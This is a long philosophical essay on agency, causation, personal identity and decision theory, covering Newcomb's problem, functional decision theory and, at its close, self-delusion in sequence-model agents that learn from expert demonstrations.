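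The usual repair is to add that continuity preserves identity only when it does not branch. This implies that Left is the woman if Right's transplant fails but not if it succeeds, even though the outcome of Right's transplant makes no difference to how Left's states came about. Parfit accepted this and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. David Lewis proposed that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation. Richard Swinburne thinks that one of the survivors might really be the woman even if no facts about brains or memories settle which.

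Bacteria routinely branch by growing and dividing into two cells, each of which continues the parent's self-maintaining network. Both cells meet the conditions for agency in *Defining Agency*, but those conditions do not determine whether either cell is the same agent as the parent.

### How long an agent has to last

An agent must last long enough to act, and even a bacterium needs time to detect a change and respond to it. But a bacterium can act without a lasting self, as a spider does when it repairs its web. After a bacterium divides, neither new cell has to be the same individual as its parent in order to swim towards food.

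Planning requires more, because the woman's intention on Monday has to help cause what happens on Friday. Left and Right both meet this condition, so causal continuity seems to be enough for carrying out a plan. But a planner usually assumes that only one person will carry out the plan, and if the woman booked one seat on the train, Left and Right will have to decide who gets it. Bratman's claim that plans help make someone the same agent over time also suggests that planning partly creates a lasting self rather than simply presupposing one.

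Responsibility seems to require identity, since people are not normally to blame for what someone else did. Locke called "person" a "forensic term", meaning that it concerns actions and what they deserve. But suppose the woman robbed a bank before the operation. If only the robber herself can deserve punishment, and branching ends her existence, nobody now deserves it. If causal continuity is enough, Left and Right both deserve it, although there was only one robber. The first result is harder to accept, because both remember planning the robbery and still have the character that led to it. An event-causal theorist can say that they inherit responsibility along with the states that caused the robbery. This is harder for an agent-causal theorist, because if the woman herself caused the robbery, someone not identical to her did not.

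## Whether the idea of causation comes from acting

Davidson used the idea of a cause to explain what it is to act. Other philosophers instead use acting to explain causation. They may mean that people get the idea of a cause from acting, that a definition of "cause" has to mention agents, or that causal relations themselves depend on agents. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two, just as the fact that people presumably first learned about heat by feeling warm does not make heat a feeling.

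### Willing and power

Reid thought that people would probably have no idea of a cause if they were not conscious of their own voluntary efforts to produce effects. A woman who raises her arm knows what it is to make something happen. She can then say that the wind caused a tree to fall, though Reid considered this a looser use of "cause".

Hume had already argued against this view in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He agreed that we are conscious of willing a movement and of the movement that follows, but denied that we are conscious of any power connecting them. If we were, he argued, we would understand how a thought can move matter, which nobody does. We would also know why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver, whereas we learn only from experience which organs it can move. His third argument was that the will acts on the arm through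 nerves and muscles, and someone who has never heard of nerves can hardly be aware of a power over them.

Hume also described a man whose arm has just become paralysed. When he tries to move it, the trying feels the same as it did when he was healthy. He now lacks the power to move his arm, so this feeling cannot be an awareness of that power, and it was not one before the paralysis either. Reid partly agreed, holding that we are conscious of our exertions but only infer our power. But the paralysed man exerts himself too, so exertion is not a reliable sign of power. If acting teaches people about causes, they must learn from trying and succeeding rather than from the feeling of trying.

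A recent version of Reid's view puts more weight on success. Fuchs (2026) argues in *The experiential basis of concepts* that our prototypical experience of causation is moving objects ourselves, which includes both the effort against their resistance and the result. His claim that "Causality is originally agent causality" is about experience and concepts. Unlike O'Connor's theory, it does not imply that an agent's causing something is irreducible to causation by events. Part of Fuchs's evidence is that we say wind "pulls" on branches and water "drives" a mill wheel, as if they were people at work.

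Such metaphors are weak evidence about origins. We also speak of the eye of a needle, but nobody concludes that we need eyes to have the idea of a hole. Fuchs also describes an experiment in which some kittens moved around freely while others rode passively in a small carriage. After a few weeks the active kittens found their way about normally, while the passive ones stumbled and bumped into things. This is better evidence that an animal has to act to learn, but the kittens learned about space rather than causation. Fuchs also reports that patients with damage to the motor cortex can still understand verbs of action, so understanding these verbs does not require an intact motor cortex, though the patients may have needed one to learn them.

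### Causes as means to ends

In "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993), Peter Menzies and Huw Price went beyond the origin of the idea and defined causation itself in terms of agency: A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. R. G. Collingwood had described a practical sense of "cause" along these lines in 1940. Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, illustrates it with eating vitamin C to prevent scurvy.

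To say when a means is effective, Menzies and Price introduced agent probabilities. The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would have if someone freely chose to bring about A. In the notation that Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, reproduces, A is a means to B if and only if

P_A(B) > P_¬A(B)

where ¬A is the non-occurrence of A. By this test, heating a cabin is a means to a high reading on its thermometer, but holding a match to the thermometer is not a means to a warm cabin. Pearl's "do" gives the same verdicts, with an intervention in place of the free act.

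Because correlation is symmetric, Hans Reichenbach's earlier probabilistic theory had to stipulate that causes come before their effects. Menzies and Price tried to do without this stipulation by treating the act that brings about an event A as the start of a new history for A. Seeing someone go into a doctor's office is some evidence that they are ill, but you cannot make yourself healthy by staying out. Your free decision would not be the usual evidence about your health. Price had to defend this way of reasoning against Newcomb's problem, in which a choice seems to be evidence about something already settled.

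### Circularity and colour

The obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because to bring something about is to cause it. The definition would then use the idea of causation twice, once when the agent brings about A and again when she brings about B by means of A.

Menzies and Price replied by comparing causation with colour. On a common theory, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. This also seems circular, because "red" appears on both sides. But a child can learn from samples what it is to look red, without first having a definition of red. Menzies and Price argued that children similarly know from an early age what it is to do one thing and thereby achieve another. For them, the idea of causation comes from "success in the ordinary business of achieving our ends", and not, as Hume thought, from mere succession.

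This reply avoids Hume's objection about paralysis, because the paralysed man tries without succeeding. It also explains how someone could acquire the idea without a definition, but it does not rule out that the idea is already that of causing. A child who learns by example what it is to knock over a tower of bricks may simply have learned a case of causation. Menzies and Price could then be right about how people learn the concept, even though they have not defined it in other terms. Read this way, their account also avoids circularity when combined with the standard theory of action, which explains acting in terms of causing.

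### Causes that nobody can control

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but nobody can bring about such friction as a means to an earthquake. Collingwood was willing to say that there are no causes beyond human control. Menzies and Price wanted to keep such causes, and again used the comparison with colour. Part of the sun's interior may have a colour even though no normal observer could survive there to see it. We can ascribe a colour to it because it physically resembles things people can see.

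Seismologists can move plates in artificial simulations. Menzies and Price argued that such a simulation works as it does because of its intrinsic features, which they took to be non-causal. On their view, if the real plates share those features, we may infer that their friction caused the earthquake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, a small model can look like the real thing and still leave out processes that matter only on a large scale. The model has to resemble the plates in causally relevant respects, so the definition relies on the notion of causation it was meant to explain.

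One might say instead that friction between tectonic plates caused the earthquake because the earthquake would not have happened if someone had been able to stop the friction. This works well enough for the plates, where we can imagine a very powerful engineer. It is much less clear that it works for the early universe, which was too hot for atoms to exist, let alone agents. We would rely on physics to decide what would have happened if someone had intervened there, and our experience of acting would not help.

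Ordinary, controllable causes also pose a problem, because an act can be free without separating causes from mere correlates. Suppose an experimenter sets the needle of a barometer by hand, but likes to make it match the air pressure. However free his act is, storms will still follow low readings. Or suppose he freely gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because being treated makes them hopeful. His act makes recovery more likely, but the drug does not cause it.

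### Interventions without agents

Woodward's alternative keeps the link between causing and manipulating but replaces the free act with an intervention, which must set the supposed cause by itself and have no other connection with the effect. Both of the experimenter's acts fail this test. Air pressure, which causes storms, also determines where he puts the needle. Giving patients the drug raises their hopes, which affects their recovery independently of the drug itself.

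These acts are ruled out because of their causal relations, not because they are unfree, so the definition does not have to mention agents. The theory can therefore cover causes beyond human control, such as the moon's pull on the tides. Changing that pull without disturbing the tides in some other way may even be physically impossible, since any body massive enough to move the moon would also pull on the sea. Woodward thinks it is enough that we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed.

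Woodward's definition of an intervention is still causal, so he does not offer his account as a reduction of causation. He denies that the account is viciously circular, because someone can check whether an act is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. Pearl's definition is more open to this charge because it requires an intervention on X to leave all other mechanisms intact, apparently including any mechanism by which X affects Y.

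Menzies came to agree with much of this. In a 2006 review of Woodward's book, he accepted that using an openly causal notion of intervention is better than attempting a reduction. Strandin nevertheless thinks Woodward's account is viciously circular and cannot tell us what causal claims mean. But he accepts part of it as a sufficient condition for causation, which helps explain why people learn more from experiments than from watching.

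People could still first come to know causes by acting, even if causation itself does not depend on agents. Applying Woodward's conditions for an intervention requires already knowing some causes, so an infant must learn her first causes without applying them. When a baby kicks at random and a toy above her rattles, her kicks probably have no common cause with the rattling. She is therefore carrying out something close to an intervention, though she doesn't know the conditions for one.

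### The direction of causation

Price still thought that agents matter to causation itself, partly for reasons that come from physics. In 1913 Bertrand Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age", because the basic laws of physics relate whole states of the world and do not single out causes. In Newtonian physics, a state of the world determines earlier states as well as later ones. This symmetry doesn't explain why people say that striking a match causes a flame, and never that the flame causes the striking.

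In his causal perspectivalism, Price traces the idea of causation to the situation of an agent, who has information about the past and deliberates about the future. On this view, B is an effect of A if, from an agent's perspective, controlling A is a way of controlling B. Price imagines a part of the universe where thermodynamic processes, such as the spread of heat, run in the opposite direction to ours. Agents there would deliberate about what we call the past and take causation to run in that direction, and on Price's view neither they nor we would be wrong.

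This doesn't mean that people can choose what causes what. All human agents face the same way in time, so they agree that matches light fires. But an opponent can grant that reversed agents would disagree with us and still argue that, if the thermodynamic asymmetry explains why agents face one way, it may also explain the direction of causation directly, even where there are no agents.

Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, try to give Price's view a physical basis without requiring agents to be human. Their causal agent is a machine with sensors, actuators (parts that act on the world), a memory that stores records of both, and a learning system. In the simplest example, the machine fires particles at a hill. Low-energy particles come back and high-energy ones go over the top. The machine records which kind it fired and whether the particle came back,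 and it gets a reward each time one does. It starts by firing both kinds equally often and learns to fire almost only low-energy particles.

An outside observer who cannot read the memory sees a powered device that now heats a distant absorber more slowly. Milburn and Shrapnel hold that thermodynamics gives a complete description from this standpoint without mentioning causes. For them, the causal relation is what the machine has learned about how its action records correlate with its sensor records. Sensors alone would not be enough, because two readings can rise and fall together without either causing the other, as the light and temperature readings of a rover on Mars do.

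In a second example the machine has two switches, each with two settings, and one sensor that reads 0 or 1. There are 16 possible rules connecting the switches to the sensor. If ε is the error rate that the machine can tolerate and δ the chance of exceeding it, the number of trials needed is

N ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln 16)

With both ε and δ at 0.05, a rule that fits 116 trials is good enough. The machine can learn such a rule from its own records, without any experience of freedom or effort.

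The direction of causation comes from a physical difference between actuators and sensors. An actuator starts in a high-energy state and does work on the world, while a sensor starts in a low-energy state and the world does work on it. Reversing time in the equations swaps their roles, but from inside the machine, some records are still of actions and others of sensations. In the reversed version of the particle example, the correlation the machine has learned stays the same. Milburn and Shrapnel speculate that no agent could work out from such learning which way time runs in the universe at large.

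Milburn and Shrapnel admit that the model does not explain volition, because the machine can choose its actions at random. Locating causal relations inside the machine is also a problem, since the hill turns back the low-energy particles whether or not anything keeps a record. They also use causal terms to define a sensor, as something whose state the world changes, and an actuator, as something that can change the world. They could restate the difference in terms of work and energy, but then it would be a physical difference that holds from every perspective.

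### Choices as variables to set

*Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* (Ismael, 2007) argues that deterministic laws of nature would not mean that the distant past forces us to act as we do. People often feel that it would, which Ismael attributes to a mistake about causes. Deterministic laws make it possible to calculate later states from earlier ones, and often earlier from later, but they do not describe anything pushing anything else. Causal models add information about the results of interventions. For example, firing a weather forecaster will not prevent rain, however accurate his forecasts. In Ismael's view, this information matters mainly to someone who is deciding what to do.

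A person making a decision cannot treat her own choice as something to predict. The facts constrain what she can correctly say about someone else's choice, but any answer she settles on about her own present choice becomes true because she settles on it, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Evidence cannot guide her, so "Will I raise my arm?" becomes "Should I?", and she has to consider what would follow from each option. In her own causal model of the situation, her choice is a variable to be set, with no arrows leading into it. This holds only for her and only while she deliberates. A friend can predict her decision from evidence, and she can predict what she will decide next week in the same way.

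Ismael traces the idea of compulsion to the experience of acting. She imagines a parent in a video arcade who is resting a hand on a machine and notices that the hand's restless movements are controlling something on the screen. After experimenting with the knobs and pedals, the parent is playing the game. Repeatedly acting and watching the result produces a sense that one makes things happen and that they have to happen. Ismael agrees with Hume that people then project this feeling onto nature. When they think about determinism, they imagine the early universe doing to them what their hands do to a ball.

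This is a good explanation of why determinism feels like compulsion, but it does not show that people are free. A man choosing under hypnosis also has to treat his choice as open, even though his friends may know that the hypnotist settled it beforehand. When a person deliberates, the choice has no causes in that person's own model, but it may still have causes of any kind.

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument also avoids talk of compulsion. He argues that if determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail everything we do, and since we control neither, we do not control what we do. According to Hoefer's (2016) review of *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael denies that the past and the laws are wholly outside our control. She holds that the laws of the universe as a whole summarise everything that happens, including our actions. She also holds that because determinism works in both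 directions in time, our actions constrain the microscopic details of the past. Hoefer accepts the second point and thinks it is enough to answer the Consequence Argument, but he adds that we do not cause the past to be one way or another. Someone who thinks control is a kind of causing will therefore not accept that constraining the past gives us control of it.

Ismael's book also describes the self that makes these choices. She rejects the idea of a simple soul and compares a person to a corporation, whose many parts do different jobs while an executive committee gathers information about the corporation and its surroundings, weighs it, and sends decisions to the parts that carry them out. On her account, a self is a system that governs itself in this way, which requires planning for the distant future as well as reacting to the present. This resembles Velleman's view that the agent is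 whatever steps back from a person's motives and decides between them, although Ismael describes a set of abilities rather than a single desire.

Hoefer objects that the comparison leaves the role of consciousness unclear. A corporation is not conscious, and its committee can do its work only because the members are people who can already deliberate. Putting such members inside the brain would explain a self in terms of smaller selves. Ismael acknowledges that nobody yet knows what consciousness contributes to decisions, and Hoefer does not think this gap undermines her general picture. But it matters to Reid's claim, because he thought people get the idea of a cause from being conscious of their own efforts, and a system could govern itself as Ismael describes without being conscious of anything.

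## One's own choice as a cause in decision theory

According to Ismael, a person deciding what to do has to treat her choice as a variable with no causes. Decision theorists, who study which choices are rational, disagree about what she should do when her choice does have causes and someone else knows them. They mostly agree that an agent should weight how much she wants each outcome by its probability. But an act can be relevant to an outcome's probability either because it causes the outcome or because it is a sign of something that has already happened, and they disagree about whether both should count.

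### Good news and good effects

Evidential decision theory counts both. It gives an act the value

Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

where U(outcome) is a number for how much the agent wants the outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. In the version that uses Pearl's notation, the value of an act is

Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

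Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory* that an evidential theorist asks which act would be the best news, while a causal theorist asks which act would cause the best outcome. The two agree whenever an act is correlated only with things it causes. They can disagree when there is a confounder. Ismael gives the example of bad breath, which is correlated with cancer because smoking causes both. Fresh breath may be good news about a smoker's health, but sucking mints will not protect him from cancer.

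An evidential theorist can agree about the mints. The man knows that a mint freshened his breath, so he can't infer anything about his health from its freshness. Ellery Eells gave a similar answer to a standard philosophical example in which evidential theory seems to tell people not to smoke, even though smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Someone who notices how much he wants to smoke already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking would add nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential theory, but even they call this example badly confused, since it works only if people do not know their own desires.

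### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published a harder case in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right about 99 per cent of such choices has already predicted hers. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain.

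If we measure utility in dollars, the evidential values are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so an evidential theorist takes one box. For a causal theorist, intervening on the woman's choice leaves the earlier prediction as it was. If p is her probability that the opaque box is full, p is the same whichever option she considers:

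one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, and therefore whatever the predictor predicted.

The predictor does not have to be very good for the theories to disagree. If he is right with probability r whichever option people choose, an evidential theorist takes one box when

r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

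which is true when r is greater than 0.5005. She should then give up a certain $1,000 because of a predictor who beats a coin by one guess in 2,000.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box usually leave rich. Causal theorists such as James Joyce can accept this, but they reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that each of them could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. One-boxers can grant the point about the $1,000 and still deny that taking both boxes is rational.

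Yudkowsky and Soares think that another case counts more clearly against evidential theory. A woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true:

- There are no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
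- There are termites, and she will not pay.

An evidential theorist pays once she has the letter, because paying would be conclusive evidence that she has no termites. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and knowing her own desires does not help her avoid the mistake.

### Whether a choice is an intervention

A causal theorist evaluates the woman's choice in Newcomb's problem as if it were an intervention, but it isn't one. Something about her, such as her habits of thought, causes her choice, and the predictor relied on the same thing when he decided whether to fill the box. Her choice therefore fails Woodward and Hitchcock's condition about shared causes, as does a man's striking a match on his way to light the stove.

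Causal theorists can accept this. We can ask what would happen if something set the woman's choice from outside, even though nothing will. But they still have to explain why the answer should guide someone who knows that her choice arises in the usual way. Suppose the predictor never makes mistakes, and a causal theorist leaves with $1,000. She will think that if she had taken one box, she would have left with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares object that she is imagining that a perfect predictor would have failed on this one occasion. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of their paper, Schwarz replies that the causal theorist need not imagine anything impossible about the woman. In the imagined case, she decides to take one box and does so, but the prediction is wrong, which is possible if the predictor is merely very reliable.

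Frank Ramsey defended a similar view of choice in 1929. He held that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to any past event, although other people, or we at a later time, can treat them as signs of the past. Ismael builds on his related remark that one's own present action is an "ultimate contingency". She also quotes Pearl's observation that interventions disappear if a model includes the whole universe, since nothing is left outside to intervene. She therefore counts a choice as an intervention only from the chooser's own standpoint.

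If Ramsey is right, the woman's choice gives her no evidence about the prediction, and even an evidential theorist should take both boxes. Menzies and Price's agent probabilities rely on much the same idea. But the woman knows how accurate the predictor has been. If 99 in 100 of the people who took one box found a million in it, she needs a reason to think her own case is different. Her being the one who chooses is not such a reason, because each of them was choosing too.

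Price has also questioned whether causal decision theory favours taking both boxes. Price and Liu (2018) point out in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, causal theorists should take one box too. The idea that her choice has this effect is absurd on a process theory of causation, because no energy or momentum travels from the woman's choice back to the prediction. It is easier to accept on Price's causal perspectivalism, because to the woman, taking one box looks like an excellent way to control whether it contains the million. So causal decision theory does not settle Newcomb's problem without an account of causation.

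### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers go further than Ramsey and think that a person deciding what to do cannot rationally assign any probability to the actions she is considering. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of this thesis. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends it against Wlodek Rabinowicz.

One argument that people cannot assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to do it is based on betting. Ramsey measured how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. Suppose a man is choosing between tea and coffee and hardly minds which he has. A friend offers to sell him a ticket that pays $10 if he has tea. He can buy it at almost any price below $10 and then order tea, so the price he will pay doesn't show how likely he thought he was to have tea. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce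 on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the thesis is true if we measure belief in Ramsey's way, but that it is trivial to extend his model so that the thesis is false. The man may know that he orders coffee nine times out of ten, and perhaps bets just cannot measure this belief.

Another argument is that prediction would leave nothing to decide, but this counts only against certainty. If the man were certain that he would have coffee, he could hardly regard tea as an option, but a probability of 0.9 leaves both options open.

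Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects these and other arguments and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own acts. Joyce also allows such probabilities, but Liu and Price think his disagreement with Levi's side is largely about what words such as "belief", "prediction" and "intention" mean. If a woman says she will take one box because she has just decided to, Joyce may call this a belief about what she will do, while others call it an intention. Either way, it does not rest on the kind of evidence an observer would use. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price again try to separate a valid core of the thesis from disputes over terms.

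Katia Vavova describes the thesis as a claim about whether it is rational to take evidence of one's own likely behaviour into account. This is different from having no belief about what one will do, since someone might have such a belief and set it aside when deciding. An example from Yudkowsky and Soares suggests a reason to set it aside. A woman can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits someone's brain and makes them do the opposite of what they would have done, after which they need a $1,000 check-up. If she is already almost sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray has hit her. An evidential theorist would therefore take the $1, so her expectation would be self-fulfilling.

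A prediction of one's own act can matter to a causal theorist too. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death decides where to go by predicting where the man will be, and he is never wrong. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. If he expects to stay, Death is probably coming to Damascus, so a causal theorist tells him to flee. Once he expects to flee, the same reasoning tells him to stay. Joyce's solution is to let him revise his probabilities until neither option looks better. If q is his probability of staying, this happens when

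(1 − q) × 1,000,000 = q × 1,000,000 − 1,000

so q = 0.5005, and each option seems to be worth $499,500.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the man will die wherever he goes, so he should stay and save the $1,000. They add that a causal theorist would not pay even $1 for a coin whose toss Death could not predict. He would calculate that deciding by the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, the same as his other options, but it would in fact raise his chance of survival from zero to one half. Schwarz replies that most causal theorists do not think their theory gives the wrong answer in such cases. But it is hard to see how the man could regret buying the coin, and he can work this out in advance.

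*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that full information about an agent who is free to choose, and about her situation, will not always be enough to predict her act, even if she does not decide at random. For example, someone who hears the prediction before acting and is determined to defy it will make it false. This difficulty does not arise in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor keeps his prediction to himself.

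### Choosing for every copy

Yudkowsky and Soares think that evidential theorists respect too many correlations and causal theorists too few. In their functional decision theory, an agent regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and asks what would follow if that function had a different output. If f is the function and x is what she has observed, an act is worth

Σ P(outcome | do(f(x) = act)) × U(outcome)

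Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they call subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, each adding 6288 and 1048. Both display 7336, and neither display causes the other. But both depend on what the sum is, so someone who imagines one working calculator giving a different answer should imagine the other giving it too. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other.

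In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of how the woman decides, so his prediction and her choice depend on the same function. That function is not an event, and her choice does not reach back in time to cause the prediction. Functional theory therefore gives an expected payoff of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, as evidential theory does. But under functional theory, she should not pay the man who wrote about termites, because the termites do not depend on how she decides.

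The theory's effect on the idea of an agent is clearest in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A woman and her exact psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way. The woman's own payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal theorist defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in place of the predictor. A functional theorist reasons that if "this very course of reasoning" ends in cooperation, her twin will cooperate too. She therefore compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

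In the question "What should I do?", a causal theorist uses "I" to refer to one human being in one room, while a functional theorist uses it to refer to a course of reasoning that two human beings are carrying out in separate rooms. Mele's agent is simply a human being who acts, so it could not be in both rooms. Left and Right, the survivors of Parfit's divided-brain operation, would be two people, but they could count as a single chooser as long as they reasoned alike from the same information.

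Functional theorists use "I" in two ways. It refers to the shared reasoning when the woman who cooperates asks what to choose, but to one human being when she asks what each choice is worth to her, because she wants $1,000,000 for herself and may not care what her twin gets. The theory does not replace an account of what causes actions either. A function has no location and cannot press a button, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what kind of thing it is. An event-causal theorist could still hold that the woman's own mental states cause her movement and her twin's states cause the twin's.

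Schwarz would rather change what the woman wants. If she cared about her twin's money as much as her own, cooperating would yield a total of $2,000,000 if the twin cooperated and $1,001,000 if the twin defected, while defecting would yield $1,001,000 and $2,000. A causal theorist with these desires would cooperate without supposing that she chooses for anyone else. This would not help a selfish woman, but Schwarz thinks he would give these desires to an agent he was designing to succeed in a world like ours.

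### Choosing what has already happened

Schwarz's main objection is that functional theorists try to choose options that are no longer available. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is very good at predicting who pays, and you will never be in such a position again. A functional theorist refuses to pay, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

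A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that you may be wrong about who "you" are. You could be a hypothetical version of yourself whom the blackmailer is considering, and if that version refuses, she never contacts the real you. Schwarz was not persuaded, because he is sure that he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

William MacAskill makes a similar objection with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor long ago simulated your decision, and put the bomb there only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions. A functional decision theorist takes the left-hand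 box, because if his decision procedure selected that box, there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that any reasonable theory must recommend the option with the better outcome when people know exactly what each option will bring.

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski defends the choice by looking at the odds before anyone sees the boxes. People who would take the left-hand box burn only once in 10²⁴ cases, while those who would take the right-hand box always lose $100. By this standard, the left-hand box is better unless burning is as bad as losing more than $10²⁶. Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who complains about a good bet after losing it. But unlike the gambler, she can still back out by paying $100, so the objection is hard to dismiss unless she has some way of binding herself beforehand.

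Another commenter thinks the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it also saw a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you care only about yourself, you should then take the right-hand box, since a simulation loses nothing by doing so and a real person avoids burning. The commenter argues that a close relative of functional theory does not allow this selfishness, because it "forces an agent to be altruistic to its copies". On that view, the change in what "I" refers to affects what the agent can want as well as what she chooses.

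MacAskill suggests judging acts and people separately. It may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates with twins and refuses blackmailers, even though defecting or paying is the right act on a given occasion. By causal theory's own standard, people should sometimes stop following it, which Yudkowsky and Soares find odd in a theory of rational choice. They also claim that functional theorists end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. Functional theorists face fewer blackmailers over a lifetime, but once blackmailed, causal theorists do better.

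### What counts as the same procedure

Functional decision theory also needs an account of what would be true if a function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack one. The supposition is mathematically impossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility. If so, the supposition would imply that the opaque box is both full and empty.

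Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. This would be a good answer if the agent did not yet know what her procedure would output, as Levi and Spohn might expect of someone still deliberating. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a functional theorist can be almost certain she will take one box and still consider taking both. She is then supposing something she believes to be impossible, which is different from reasoning about a conjecture that, for all she knows, could be true.

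It can also be unclear who else is running the procedure. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable but has reason to think that his father followed functional theory when facing the same choice. If the theory advised against having children, the man might never have existed, so he has children and is miserable. A reader objected that the father and every earlier ancestor would have needed the same reason, which makes the story inconsistent. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that the father probably followed the theory.

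MacAskill raises the opposite problem, that a predictor need not run anyone's procedure. The predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It seems functional theorists must then treat the predictor's success as mere correlation and take both boxes, although taking one is just as strongly associated with getting the million. Demski is willing to accept this for some weak predictors. He adds that Scots' reasons for their choices may be partly the woman's own reasons, in which case her choice and theirs are not wholly independent.

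The hardest question for the theory is what makes two physical processes the same computation. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function in different notation if the foreign sign has the opposite meaning. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines settles which is true. By the same reasoning, nothing in the woman and the predictor's simulation of her settles whether they run the same procedure, so nothing in them settles whether she should take one box.

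If "I" refers to a computation, and where that computation is running depends on how an observer reads the symbols, then the observer also decides how many places "I" am in. Barandiaran and colleagues faced a similar problem when they argued that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not depend on an observer in this way. He thinks others need such an account too, because anyone who believes that suffering depends on what a brain computes must also believe there is a fact about what it computes.

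## How a learning system separates its actions from its observations

Decision theorists disagree about whether a person should treat her own choice as evidence. Engineers face a related problem with sequence models, programs that learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A language model is a sequence model for text. Engineers can turn such a program into an agent by training it on records of what an expert saw and did, having it predict the expert's next action, and carrying out the prediction. The program's action is then added to the record, where it looks just like one of the expert's.

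Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that this can lead the program to false conclusions even if it predicts the expert perfectly. The program treats an output it chose as evidence about the world, an error they called self-delusion.

### The prize or the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program learns from many such rounds but never sees what the expert knew. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box that the expert opens, then

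P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

The program predicts well when it only watches the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, the program predicts a prize with certainty and is right every time.

Now let the program choose. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it updates on this choice as it did on the expert's, it gets

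P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1

It would have been equally certain of the prize if it had picked box 2. But a random choice finds the prize only half the time. The expert's choice was evidence because the position of the prize caused it, and the program's choice had no such cause. An intervention represents this by removing the arrow from θ to a:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

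P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2

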